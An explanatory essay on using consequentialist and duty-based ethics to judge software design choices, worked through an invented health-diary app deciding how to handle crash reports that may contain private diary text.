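# Utilitarian and duty-based analysis as tools for software design decisions

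## Two ways of judging a design decision

A software design decision is a choice between technical options that fixes how a system behaves, including what it does by default. Some of these decisions help certain people while harming or wronging others. Software teams that use moral philosophy to judge such decisions mostly draw on two families of theory. Consequentialists compare the outcomes of each option, while deontologists ask what we owe to people and rule out some acts even when the results would be good.

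### When a technical choice is also a moral one

The team building a photo-sharing app has to decide whether a new album is visible to everyone or only to its owner by default. That default applies to users who never open the settings page, and also affects the people in their photos, who may never have heard of the app.

Suppose a clinic's booking website keeps an error log. An engineer wants to add the full web address of each page that fails, because that makes faults much easier to trace. But the address includes the department's name, so the change would let every contractor who can read the log find out who tried to book with the sexual health department.

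Release dates work the same way. Suppose an update closes a security hole but stops the app from working with screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind people. The team will probably see the release date as a scheduling problem, but if it ships on Friday, blind customers lose the app until the next fix, two weeks later. If it waits, everyone stays exposed to the security hole for those two weeks.

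The people in these cases are stakeholders, a term for anyone the system affects, whether or not they use it. The friend in the photo is as much a stakeholder as the person who uploaded it.

It is reasonable to ask whether each option is legal and profitable, but the answers don't settle which one is right. Deborah Johnson's *Ethics and Information Technology*, a chapter of her textbook *Computer Ethics*, includes the case of Ellen Simonetti, a flight attendant who lost her job at Delta Air Lines after she posted pictures of herself in uniform on her blog. American employers can dismiss most staff with little cause, so Delta may well have acted lawfully, but that doesn't settle whether a company ought to fire someone over a personal blog. The law can also lack an answer when a technology is new. The legal scholars who wrote up the case found no precedents about blogs.

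A business may also do the right thing only because it is profitable. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the German philosopher behind the best-known duty-based theory, described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, including children, because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. The customers are treated fairly only as long as it is profitable. Similarly, a firm that protects its users' data purely to avoid bad publicity has no reason to do so once it is confident that nobody will find out about a leak.

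Common practice can't replace moral analysis either. "Every app in the store does this" describes what developers do, and Johnson points out that nothing follows from it about what they should do. She doesn't claim that moral considerations always outweigh legal and economic ones. Sometimes they plainly do, as when a seller lies about the lead in a toy's paint. More often the considerations are hard to separate, and she claims only that people decide better when they have looked at the moral ones too.

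### Judging by outcomes

Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* uses promises to show how much this leaves out. Suppose a company promised never to sell its customers' addresses. A consequentialist would worry about the effects of breaking that promise, such as angry customers and less trust in the company's next promise, but would give no weight to the promise itself.

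In utilitarianism, the best-known version, the best act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), treated the interest of a community as the sum of its members' interests, and approved of an action when it tended to add more to the community's happiness than it took away. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), stressed that people making a decision must give their own happiness the same weight as a stranger's. This is a demanding requirement for a software company, because its revenue then matters only through its effect on the people who live on it, each of whom counts no more than a user.

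Utilitarianism judges a decision by its total gains and losses, not by how many people benefit, so the popular slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is slightly inaccurate. Suppose a redesign saves 900 people one minute a day each but adds ten minutes a day for each of the 100 others, who relied on a keyboard shortcut. Nine people in ten are better off, but the gains total 900 minutes a day and the losses 1,000, so a utilitarian who counts only minutes will reject the redesign.

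Classic utilitarianism is really a bundle of claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates eleven of them, and a person can accept most of them or reject them one at a time. That matters to anyone who wants to use the theory on a product:

- Bentham counted only pleasure and pain. Later utilitarians often count satisfied preferences instead, and other consequentialists add goods such as knowledge, freedom or friendship.
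- In the classic version, a benefit to someone badly off weighs the same as an equal benefit to someone comfortable. A consequentialist may drop this and give extra weight to the worst off.
- The classic test looks at what actually happens. Nobody in a planning meeting knows that yet, so a forward-looking analysis has to work with the outcomes people can expect.

So two teams can both do a "utilitarian analysis" of the same feature without making mistakes and still disagree, because they made different choices from this list and didn't write them down.

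Utilitarians can also choose between judging single acts and judging general rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* uses the example of John Wilkes Booth's killing of Abraham Lincoln. An act utilitarian asks what followed from that killing, while a rule utilitarian asks about the effects of killing as a type of action. The distinction has some relevance to software because a default is more like a rule than a single act, doing the same thing to every user who encounters it.

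Mill also answered the objection that there's never time to work out the consequences of everything. Sailors go to sea with an almanac in which the calculations have already been done, and he argued that moral rules can do the same job. An engineer who never writes passwords to a log, without weighing it up each time, is following such a rule. This use of rules also explains why Mill could be a utilitarian and still be strict about lying. A convenient lie weakens people's reliance on one another's word, and he thought that loss nearly always outweighs the convenience. He allowed exceptions, such as keeping bad news from someone dangerously ill.

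The standard objection to utilitarianism is a case called Transplant. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. If the choice has no other effects, killing the healthy patient produces the better total outcome. Many consequentialists reply by judging rules instead of individual acts, since a policy of harvesting organs from healthy patients would have very bad consequences by any count. Their critics find this unsatisfying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), such replies are attempts to copy the attractive parts of duty-based ethics.

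### Duties, rights and character

The rival view, deontology, holds that duties or rights require some acts and forbid others, even when violating those duties or rights would have better results. In its strict and most familiar form, it forbids committing a wrong even to prevent several wrongs of the same kind.

Suppose a messaging company's security team could stop an intruder from reading five customers' private messages, but only by secretly reading a sixth customer's. A consequentialist can count every privacy violation as a grave harm and still conclude that one is better than five. A strict deontologist says the team may not do it, because the duty governs the team's own conduct and reducing the total number of violations doesn't fulfill it. Philosophers call such a duty a side constraint, meaning that it limits which options are allowed and isn't weighed against other considerations.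 A right is the same relation from the customer's side. If the team has a duty to leave the messages alone, the customer has a claim on the team that it do so.

Kant held that all duties follow from one principle of reason, the Categorical Imperative. He stated it in several forms, two of which appear often in applied work.

The first is the universal-law formula. It tests a maxim, which is the rule a person is acting on, stated as "in situation S, do A for reason R". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* lays the test out in four steps, following a reading by the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls:

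1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on it, as if by a law of nature.
3. Ask whether the maxim is even conceivable in that world.
4. If it is, ask whether you could rationally will to act on it there.

Kant's example is a man who needs money and promises to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. Under the test, he has to imagine a world where everyone makes false promises whenever it suits them. Nobody there would believe a promise, so the practice of promising would not exist. The maxim fails at step three because the man's plan depends on that practice: the lender has to believe him. People often misread this as a warning that the results would be bad if everyone lied.

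A maxim that fails at step three gives rise to what Kant called a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for convenience. A maxim of never helping anyone passes step three, since we can conceive of a world where people ignore each other, but it fails at step four. The result is an imperfect duty to help others sometimes and to some extent, with room to choose when.

The humanity formula, which forbids treating people merely as means, is easier to grasp. The word "merely" matters because using people is normal and mostly harmless. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get across town much as a rider uses a horse, but the driver has chosen this work and could agree to the passenger's treatment of him, such as paying the agreed fare. A lying promise to repay a loan violates the formula because it works only if the lender doesn't know what is going on, so he can't agree to it.

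Kant's perfect duties don't bend, and many people find that hard to live with. W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, proposed a looser arrangement that has proved handy for practical work. He listed several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand:

- fidelity, meaning keeping promises and not lying
- reparation for wrongs one has done
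- gratitude
- justice
- beneficence, or doing good to others
- self-improvement
- not injuring others

He didn't claim that the list was complete, but he thought the duty not to injure was stricter than the duty to do good. Some of the listed duties have counterparts in software. A privacy notice is a promise, and a team whose bug corrupted people's files owes them a repair.

Ross argued against utilitarians by imagining that he could do exactly as much good by keeping a promise to one person as by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing. If only the total good mattered, it wouldn't matter which he did, yet he had no hesitation in saying that he should keep the promise. He agreed that a person should break a trivial promise in an emergency, for example by missing an appointment to help the victims of an accident, but he thought this was because the duty to help was stronger, not because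 helping would do more good.

The obvious objection to Ross's account is that it gives no formula for deciding which duty is stronger. Ross accepted this, and wrote that the final judgment is never more than a considered opinion. He added that his opponents were no better off, because anyone who compares an amount of knowledge with an amount of pleasure is also relying on an opinion. This seems right, and it applies to spreadsheets too, since a weighted total may look more objective than a judgment about duties but still depends on somebody's choice of weights.

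Virtue ethicists judge conduct by the character it expresses and forms. A designer who hides the "cancel subscription" button may do little damage on any one day, but is treating customers with a kind of contempt and making that a habit. Several methods for engineering teams ask about virtue after outcomes and duties, with a question along the lines of "What sort of engineers would do this, and do we want to be them?"

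### How moral theory got into computing

Engineers reasoned in a roughly utilitarian way long before anyone taught them the word. Johnson observes that cost-benefit and risk-benefit analysis are utilitarian at the core. Textbooks like hers, first published in 1985, introduce computing students to utilitarianism, deontology, rights and virtue ethics in one chapter. She tells readers not to expect an algorithm from any of these theories.

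She borrows a comparison that suits her audience from the philosopher Caroline Whitbeck, who argued that ethical problems resemble design problems. Several teams asked to design a child's car seat that meets the safety rules, a weight limit and a cost limit will produce different seats. There is no single correct seat, but some will be better than others, and one that fails the safety rules is wrong. On this view, moral questions can also have several acceptable answers and many unacceptable ones.

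Universities were slower. The 1991 curriculum guideline for computer science degrees gave social, ethical and professional issues 11 of its 283 lecture hours, with little advice on how to fill them. Later in the 1990s, the ImpactCS project's report, *From Awareness to Action*, proposed making ethics and social impact a tenth subject area of the degree, with five units. "Major ethical models" is one of its twenty-one topics. Much of the rest is skills, such as arguing from analogy, identifying stakeholders and comparing alternative courses of action. *The Five Knowledge Units of the ImpactCS Curriculum*, a summary on the teaching site ComputingCases.org, repeats the panel's advice to teach from concrete cases and have students identify the stakeholders themselves. The current guideline gives ethics and the profession their own knowledge area.

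Professional codes of ethics were the third route by which these theories entered computing, and the ImpactCS plan has students apply the codes to cases. A code lists the commitments that a professional body sets for its members. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, members should avoid harm and be honest. The code combines a concern with outcomes and a duty but does not settle which family of theory is correct, which is probably why people from both camps can sign it. Researchers have run an experiment on whether reading the code changes what an engineer decides.

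### An invented example: the crash-report setting

A hypothetical health-diary app has one million users, who write in it about symptoms, moods, medicines and whatever else seems relevant that day.

When the app crashes, it can send the developers a crash report, a file with technical details of what the program was doing when it failed. The developers use these reports to find and fix faults. But a report can contain diary text, because the program may have had a diary entry in memory when it crashed.

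The developers have three options:

- Option A: the app sends crash reports by default.
- Option B: the app sends crash reports only if the user opts in.
- Option C: the app strips the diary text out on the phone, before anything leaves it, and asks the user once, at the first crash, whether it may send reports.

The stakeholders include more people than the million users. If someone writes about a sister's miscarriage, the diary contains private information about the sister, and a crash report might too, even though she has never installed the app. The developers also have a stake because they have to find faults using whatever information reaches them. So does any user who loses an entry to a crash that nobody has managed to fix.

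## Judging a design by its consequences

To judge a design by its consequences, a team lists its options, works out how each would affect people, and compares the totals. Bentham described most of this method in 1789. In *Occidental Engineering Case Study*, a teaching case for engineers, McFarland reduces it to adding up a positive number for each pleasure and a negative number for each pain, across everybody the act affects. Bentham thought these numbers should reflect seven things. Four carry over easily to software: how intense the effect is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how many people feel it. The other three are how soon it comes, whether it leads to more of the same, and whether it comes mixed with its opposite.

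### The procedure

1. List the options, including doing nothing.
2. List everyone the options affect, whether or not they use the product.
3. For each option, write down the possible outcomes. Each outcome needs a likelihood, a value for one affected person, and a number of people.
4. Multiply those three figures for each outcome, then add up the results.
5. Change the inputs you trust least and see whether the winner changes.

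The fourth step as a formula:

Expected total of an option = the sum, over its outcomes, of (probability × value per person × number of people)

People tend to skimp on listing the options and outcomes, which matters more than the arithmetic, because an option that nobody wrote down can't be chosen. To help engineering students identify outcomes, Guerrero's *A Utilitarian Approach to Engineering* has them consider pairs of goals that can conflict, such as cost and safety, or customers' wishes and safety. One of his questions is whether adding a feature that customers want would make the product more dangerous.

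Expected value weights each outcome by its probability because nobody knows in advance what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. One drug will very likely relieve it without quite curing it. Of two other drugs, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Say a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. Each of the other two drugs then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 90 for the first drug if its relief is treated as certain. So Jill should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows one of the others would do better.

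Those numbers are odd, since they make a man's death exactly as bad as clearing up his rash is good. But any more sensible figure for the death would only make the safe drug look better, so the answer stays the same. A lot of consequence analysis likewise uses figures that are crude but good enough to choose between the options.

Most utilitarians don't recommend calculating consequences for everyday choices. Their theory sets a standard for which acts are right but leaves open how people should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where players don't calculate forces before a shot although physics governs the ball. The encyclopedia's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons against calculating case by case. We often lack the information. Getting it can take more effort than the decision is worth. We make mistakes, especially in a hurry or when our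 own interests are involved. And people might stop trusting each other if everyone broke promises whenever they calculated that doing so would be better.

Designers don't need to calculate the consequences of renaming a button, but calculation makes more sense when they choose a default setting for a million strangers. *Act utilitarianism*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that explicit calculation is sometimes right when the stakes are high and the people involved aren't friends or family.

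### The crash-report setting in hours

The health-diary team can measure every consequence in hours of people's time per year. Doing nothing means sending no crash reports, which saves nobody any time and exposes nobody's data, so it scores zero.

Option A sends reports by default, so developers fix faults sooner and users save 400,000 hours a year that they would have spent retyping lost entries and restarting the app. But the reports are stored on a server, and the team puts the chance of a leak at 1% a year. A leak would expose 300,000 people, and the team counts each exposure as 20 hours lost, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 300,000 × 20 = 60,000 hours a year.

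Option B waits for users to opt in, so far fewer reports arrive. It saves 250,000 hours, and a leak would expose 60,000 people. Option C removes diary text from reports before they leave the phone and asks users for permission once, at the first crash. It saves 320,000 hours, takes 30,000 hours to build, and leaves no diary text to leak.

| Option | Hours saved | Hours to build | Expected loss from leaks | Net total |
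|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: on by default | 400,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 340,000 |
| B: opt-in | 250,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 238,000 |
| C: strip text, ask once | 320,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 290,000 |

A comes first, 50,000 hours ahead of C. B comes last, though a privacy-minded engineer might have picked it on instinct. B would rank below C even if leaks never happened, with 250,000 hours to C's 290,000.

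The 20 hours are a guess with a rough precedent. In 2017 criminals broke into Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Under the settlement announced by the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, victims could apply for $25 an hour for up to 20 hours spent because of the breach. That limit applied to only one part of a claim, which could reach $20,000 for lost time and money together. The settlement also concerned financial records, and a leaked diary can't be remedied the way a bank replaces a card number, because nobody can make a neighbour forget what was in it.

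### Changing the doubtful inputs

A guess like that can be inaccurate and still lead to the better option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, we can rank two options without knowing the expected value of either, as long as we know the difference between those values. So the team should ask how far each input would have to change before the other option became better. Analysts call that threshold the break-even point.

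Before counting leaks, design A is 110,000 hours ahead of design C (400,000 − 290,000). Each hour of harm assigned to an exposure takes 0.01 × 300,000 = 3,000 hours off A's total and nothing off C's. A therefore falls behind C if an exposure causes more than about 37 hours of harm (110,000 ÷ 3,000).

| Input | Figure used | A loses to C | A loses to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one exposure | 20 hours | above about 37 hours | above 62.5 hours |
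| Yearly chance of a leak | 1% | above about 1.8% | above about 3.1% |
| Hours A saves | 400,000 | below 350,000 | below 298,000 |

The last row shows that overestimating A's savings by one part in eight would erase A's lead, and few teams can predict the benefit of a crash-reporting system that closely. A team that never thought of C would also be far too confident in A, because it would believe A was the best choice up to 62.5 hours per exposure.

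Small errors also combine. Suppose an exposure causes a loss of 28 hours and the chance of a leak is 1.4%. Neither figure passes its break-even point, but together they cut A to 282,400, below C.

The comparison also depends on how many years the team counts. The team builds C only once, so in the second year C nets 320,000 hours against A's 340,000. C would beat A that year if each exposure counted as a loss of more than about 27 hours.

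The 20-hour figure is also an average. The Equifax maximum of $20,000 equals 800 hours at $25 an hour. If about one exposed person in forty suffered a loss that large and the rest lost 20 hours each, the average would exceed 37 hours and C would be the better choice.

A comes out ahead on the team's figures, but its lead is too small to rely on without checking them. The team should find out how many hours people lose to an exposure before arguing about anything else. Alternatively, it could look for a cheaper way to build C.

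### Money and metrics

Cost-benefit analysis is the same procedure with money as the unit. McFarland notes that governments and businesses use it routinely, for example to decide on a nuclear power plant, a car-safety rule or a levee. If an hour is valued at $25, option A would be worth $8.5 million a year.

Putting a price on a death involves value judgments, and McFarland describes several ways to do it. Analysts can add up a person's expected wages, which might come to $1 million. Or they can look at how people behave. If people generally won't pay $500 for airbags that cut their chance of dying by one in 10,000, they seem to value their own lives at no more than $5 million. The wage method values a rich person's life above a poor person's, and if analysts subtract what people consume, many elderly people count as liabilities. McFarland objects that the result looks scientific, so nobody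 has to defend the value judgments in public. He accepts the presence of such judgments, because ethics always involves them.

The Ford Pinto is the usual horror story about judging a design by its consequences. In the popular version, Ford calculated that burn deaths would cost it less than a safer fuel tank. The law article *Negligence* (1999) calls the example mythical. The study behind the story covered more than the Pinto and dealt with rollovers, not the rear-end collisions in the popular version. People still repeat the story, probably because they can easily imagine a company making that calculation.

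Measuring harm in hours counts a cleaner's time the same as a lawyer's, but it doesn't capture shame. A team that counts the time victims spend on the phone may leave out what the victims mind most.

In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to two random groups of users and keeps the version that scores better on some metric, such as sign-ups. Some product teams will feel that running these tests already means judging designs by their consequences. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) places optimisation methods in the same tradition as Bentham, because both look for whatever maximises a given function. But the metric in an A/B test usually reflects the company's goals rather than users' welfare. If more people subscribe because they can't find the free plan, the metric goes up and the users are worse off.

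An A/B test also can't detect much that happens rarely or outside the test groups. Suppose the diary team tested A against B for four weeks. A would give the team more reports and, in time, fewer crashes. The chance of a leak in those four weeks would be less than one in a thousand, so the test would almost certainly record no harm. It would also never record anything about the sister whose miscarriage is in somebody's diary. A test like this is a good way for the team to estimate the hours that A saves, but it can't replace the other columns.

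### When every app has the same default

So far the team has judged one decision by one company. Rule consequentialists would ask what would happen if every app sent crash reports by default.

A hundred similar apps would bring a hundred times the savings and a hundred times the expected losses, so A would still be the better choice. This would change only if the practice as a whole had effects that no single app has.

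One such effect is on what people write. Hardly anyone notices if one obscure app sends fragments of text to its developers, but if every app does it, people learn that whatever they type on a phone may end up on a company's server, and some will stop writing honestly in a diary. If the app's million users each lost an average of more than three minutes a year to the practice, A's 50,000-hour lead over C would disappear. The philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia's account disagree about a similar point, whether trust would collapse in a society where everyone calculated case by case. Here, a much smaller loss of trust could put A behind C.

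Leaks could also do more harm when combined. If most apps used the same reporting service, one break-in would expose a person's diary, dating messages and bank details together, and a blackmailer could do more with them together than separately.

Finally, if every app stripped text before sending a report, developers could share one tool, and C's 30,000 hours would fall to almost zero for each app.

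All of these favor C, so a rule consequentialist will probably choose it where a team thinking only about its own app chooses A. Judging the rule also means a team can't excuse its choice by saying that its own server is safer than most, because every team may believe that and they can't all be right.

### Minutes for many, ruin for a few

According to the Apple news site MacTrast, Steve Jobs told the engineers of the early Macintosh to make it start faster. He reckoned that saving five million users ten seconds every day would add up to dozens of lifetimes a year, so a faster start would save a dozen lives. The total is actually about 580 years annually, or seven or eight lifetimes. The engineers found the argument funny, but they cut the startup time by more than ten seconds.

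The calculation is harmless as motivation. But if the faster start had required a power supply that would electrocute one user a year, the calculation would still favor it, because seven lifetimes are more than one. Most people would be appalled. The aggregation objection is that enough tiny benefits can add up to outweigh any harm.

The crash-report example has the same structure. A saves 400,000 hours a year, or 24 minutes per user, and C saves about 19 minutes per user. Choosing A over C therefore gains each user about five minutes a year but brings a 1% chance that 300,000 people's private information becomes public.

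The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote the best-known case of this kind. Jones is lying in a television station's transmitter room with a crushed hand, getting very painful electric shocks. Freeing him requires turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match with many viewers and an hour left to play. Scanlon thinks we should free him now, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, posted during that year's tournament, doubted that this was the common view, though it's hard to tell how much he was joking.

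Opponents of aggregation can still accept some adding up of harms. Lazar defends a middle position in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*. We should save a hundred lives over one, and probably save a large enough number of people's legs over one life, but we should never prevent any number of headaches instead of saving a life. Lazar decides which harms count with a test borrowed from Alex Voorhoeve. The test is whether a person with the smaller stake would be morally required to give it up for the other person. You would have to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so headaches don't count against a life, however many people have them, but you wouldn't have to give up your legs, so lost legs do count.

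By that test, five minutes a year seem irrelevant compared with having your diary published. If the leak were certain, C would be the right choice no matter how many users there were.

But the leak isn't certain, which gives the consequentialist a good reply. Lazar says it would be absurd to treat a tiny risk of killing someone on the drive to the shops like a certain death. Norcross (1998) builds an argument on such everyday risks in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. Most of us would rather have five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying than have all of them suffer a day-long headache. Most of us also think one death is better than five million such risks, which would kill about five people. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

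Lazar worries about this too. If enough people take enough small risks for popcorn and chocolate, someone is sure to die as a result. Lazar tries five ways of extending the middle position to risky choices and finds the last most promising.

In the app's case, the reply is that if all 300,000 people were users, each would have a 0.3% chance of exposure a year. If an exposure counts as 20 lost hours, that risk is equivalent to losing less than four minutes, and each user would save 24 minutes. Judged in advance, A is therefore in every user's interest, and no one is being sacrificed for anyone else. This seems a strong argument as far as users are concerned, provided they are all in the same position. The sister is not, because she runs the risk but saves no time. Someone hiding a pregnancy from a violent partner isn't in the average position either.

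A consequentialist can respond by giving extra weight to people who end up badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which 10,000 people have 1 unit of welfare each and 100,000 people have 10, a total of 1,010,000. In a more equal alternative, the smaller group has 8 each and the larger group 9, a total of 980,000. A plain utilitarian prefers the first. If the worse-off group's welfare counts five times as much, the second has the higher total, 1,300,000 to 1,050,000.

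In the crash-report case, a much smaller multiplier is enough. C beats A if an hour lost by a leak victim counts for more than 1.83 hours lost by anyone else. Nobody can prove that 1.83 is too high or too low, and some philosophers think any multiplier violates the principle that everyone counts equally. But a team can discuss whether a victim's hour should count nearly double, and that question is easier to answer than what the perfect weight would be.

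### Uses nobody foresaw

Crash reports may be kept for years and used in ways the team didn't plan. The diary company could go bankrupt and sell its data, or a court could demand the reports in a custody case. The team can't put a probability on everything that might happen to a file over twenty years, so critics say its total of benefits and harms is meaningless.

The standard reply relies on symmetry. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter on a utilitarian website, argues that if we have no idea what the distant effects of an action will be, they give us no reason for or against it, and we can decide based on the effects we can foresee. Picking up a pen with your left hand instead of your right may set off a typhoon centuries from now, but it may equally prevent one.

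This works for pens but less well for data, because the unknown effects aren't evenly balanced. People can misuse a file only if it exists. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes cases where we have no evidence either way from cases where we have plenty of evidence but can't weigh it, and old data belongs in the second group. A team can see that A leaves more room for misuse than C without knowing which misuse will happen. It can add a separate row for unplanned uses, or set a date for deleting the reports, which removes much of the problem with little effort.

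Some consequentialists judge an act by what the person could have foreseen with reasonable care. On that view, a father who makes his children ill with rotten meat has done wrong, because he would have noticed it was rotten if he had been paying attention. A team that never asked who else could read the reports has done wrong for much the same reason.

### Rare disasters

A design with a 1% annual chance of a leak has a nearly 10% chance of at least one leak over ten years. A company that makes fifty such decisions, each with its own 1% risk, has about a 40% chance of a leak somewhere every year. People are tempted to round the 1% down to zero because nothing happens in most years. Philosophers object to any policy of ignoring small probabilities because the cut-off is arbitrary and the risks add up.

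The opposite worry is that the expected total understates how bad a disaster would be. A's expected loss of 60,000 hours a year is an average of years with no loss and rare years with a loss of 6 million hours. A beats C by 110,000 hours in a year without a leak and trails it by 5.89 million in a year with one, so it takes about 54 good years to make up for a bad one. The team estimates that leaks come once a century on average, so A still has the better expected total. Consequentialists don't have to be neutral about risk, so someone who would rather avoid the bad year, even with a somewhat worse average, can choose C without making a mistake. That preference belongs in the written analysis, where other people can see it.

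A very unlikely harm can also dominate the calculation of expected consequences. If an analyst imagines a large enough harm, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit, and then no team could release anything. Philosophers haven't found a solution without drawbacks. The obvious fix is to cap how bad any outcome can count, but then extra victims barely matter past a certain point. For most software, it's enough to ask what evidence supports the small probability, and to leave the harm out of the calculation if there is none.

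### Weights nobody can justify

Many people find it faintly obscene to ask how many saved minutes are worth one exposed miscarriage, and feel that any answer is made up. *Utilitarianism and Heuristics* quotes the philosopher Gregor Betz, who similarly objects to made-up probabilities and writes that "we should not simply make up the numbers."

Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, disagrees. He treats a probability as a person's own degree of belief, so a team can always supply one. He thinks utilitarians can hardly do without probabilities, and he seems right. A team that refuses to estimate the probability of a leak still has to pick a default, and if it picks A, it has acted as if the risk were small enough.

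The break-even method also helps with weights, because the team only has to decide whether an exposure is worth more than 37 hours, not exactly how much it is worth. If the break-even point had been two minutes or 5,000 hours, the answer would have been obvious and the team could have stopped there. Reasonable people differ about 37 hours, so the team has to ask some of them. Former victims of health-data leaks would be a good start.

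Some people will object that no number of hours can make up for a loss of privacy, because privacy and time can't be compared at all. The procedure offers no good way to answer this objection. The best the team can do is leave privacy out of the total and report separately how many people each option puts at risk, but then the procedure will no longer produce a single winner.

### Who does the estimating

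In McFarland's teaching case, a character named Deborah wants to falsify test data that exposed flaws in a system her company is building for the government. Her argument is entirely consequentialist. She claims that the system is safe enough that nobody will be hurt, and that falsifying the data will benefit the company and its staff. Telling the truth, she argues, would help nobody, and people could lose their jobs. All of these predictions come from someone who already wants to falsify the data.

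Ciriello, Mathiassen and colleagues (2025), in *Compassionate Digital Innovation*, cite a review of 659 articles in the top information systems journals, which found that 90% looked narrowly at the economic benefits to whoever was paying for the system. They argue that calculations of usefulness tend to leave out people with little power, and that calling the damage "unintended" excuses those who benefit. The review covers researchers, not product teams, but people whose bonuses depend on a launch are probably no more even-handed.

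Part of the reply is that people can also be biased when they decide without a spreadsheet. If Deborah had reached her conclusion on a hunch, nobody could have asked her where the accident figure came from. The spreadsheet lets others question the figure, but that helps only if somebody does.

The number in the diary team's table that most needs checking is the 80,000-hour gap between what A saves and what C saves, which the developers supplied. It depends on how many users will refuse when the app asks them, and on how much harder it is to fix a fault without the diary text. Developers who want full reports will tend to guess high on both. If the true gap is under 30,000 hours, C is the better choice. The team could settle most of the question by building a rough version of C, trying it on a few thousand volunteers for a month and having someone outside the team count the refusals.

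## Judging a design by duties and rights

By the diary team's figures, sending crash reports by default saves the most hours. In a duty analysis, the team instead checks each option against what it owes people and rules out any that breach a duty, however many hours they would save.

### The procedure

1. State the maxim behind each option, as "in situation S, do A for reason R".
2. Ask whether everyone could act on that maxim.
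3. Ask whether the option uses anyone without an agreement they could give or refuse.
4. List the rights and promises at stake.
5. Write each duty that survives as a requirement that someone can test.

The second step is Kant's universal-law test. In the draft textbook *Good Computing*, Huff, Frey and Cruz-Cruz (2005) explain it as a test for free riding, which means profiting from a system that works only because other people cooperate. A developer who buys fake five-star reviews is free riding, because fake reviews sell apps only as long as most reviews are real.

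The third step applies the humanity formula. Huff and colleagues say that using someone merely as a means involves deception, manipulation, force or ignorance. In software the problem is usually ignorance, since users can't refuse something they don't know about.

The fourth step needs criteria, because people can claim a right to almost anything. Huff and colleagues accept a claim only if it protects something essential to running one's own life, if that thing needs protection from other people, and if those people can respect it without giving up anything essential themselves. A customer can reasonably ask for a dark colour scheme but doesn't have a right to it.

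Each right brings duties at three levels. People must not violate it, should stop others from violating it where they can, and should help the victims of any violation. Under the right to privacy, for example, a computing specialist must not break into private files, should advise a careless client to encrypt customer records, and might have to testify as an expert for a victim who sues.

Promises go on the same list. A software company has usually made more of them than its engineers remember, in its privacy notice, app-store description, help pages and support emails.

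### The crash-report setting

The maxim behind option A is something like "when the app crashes, we will collect whatever was in memory without asking the user, so that we can fix faults sooner".

It is unclear whether everyone could act on this maxim. If every app did this, developers would still receive reports and fix faults, so the maxim doesn't defeat itself as a false promise does. Someone could argue that a diary app depends on people believing that diaries are private, and that nobody would believe this if every app copied entries. But people would probably still keep diaries and write less in them, which is a bad result but not a contradiction.

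Option A fails at the third step because it takes private notes from people without asking them. A switch in the settings doesn't help anyone who never opens the settings. The team can't justify this by saying that most users would agree if asked, because it assumes in its own figures that far fewer reports arrive when people have to opt in. Some of the people who don't opt in are just busy and others would refuse, and the team can't tell which are which without asking.

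Option B passes for the users. The sister's case is harder, because B sends the diary text of anyone who opts in, and a user can't consent on her sister's behalf. Baase's computing textbook *A Gift of Fire* describes a client who wants a database built from government records, perhaps to sell lists of convicted shoplifters or of divorced parents with young children. The records are already public, but the people on the lists never gave permission for this use. The team could reply that people often share news about their relatives, but that defence seems weaker for a file on a company's server than for a letter to a friend.

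Option C does better here, because no diary text leaves the phone, including the sister's. It passes only if the stripping works and the prompt offers a real choice. The prompt appears just after a crash, when the user may have lost an entry and wants to get back to writing. A big green "Help us fix this" button above a small grey "Not now" would bring in more reports, but C would then fail for the same reason as A.

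Sending no crash reports takes nothing from anybody, but the team also has a duty to users whose entries disappear. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2006), in *Influences on and incentives for increasing software reliability*, argue that developers have an ethical responsibility to strive for reliable software. They base this responsibility on engineering's tradition of putting the public good first and on the developer's relationship with users. Kant would call a duty to strive imperfect, so the team can choose how to fulfil it, for example by testing more before each release. The team can't use this duty to justify A while C is available.

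The duty analysis therefore removes A and leaves B and C unranked. Because A did best on hours, teams need another method to resolve the conflict between the two results.

### Duties as requirements

The fifth step turns each duty into a condition that a release can pass or fail, because a duty such as "respect users' privacy" is too vague to implement or test.

| What the team owes | Requirement | Test |
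|---|---|---|
| Not to take private notes | No diary text leaves the phone without consent | Put marker phrases in test diaries, force crashes, search the outgoing reports |
| A real choice | Refusing takes as many taps as agreeing, and the app works the same afterwards | Count the taps, then ask trial users what they agreed to |
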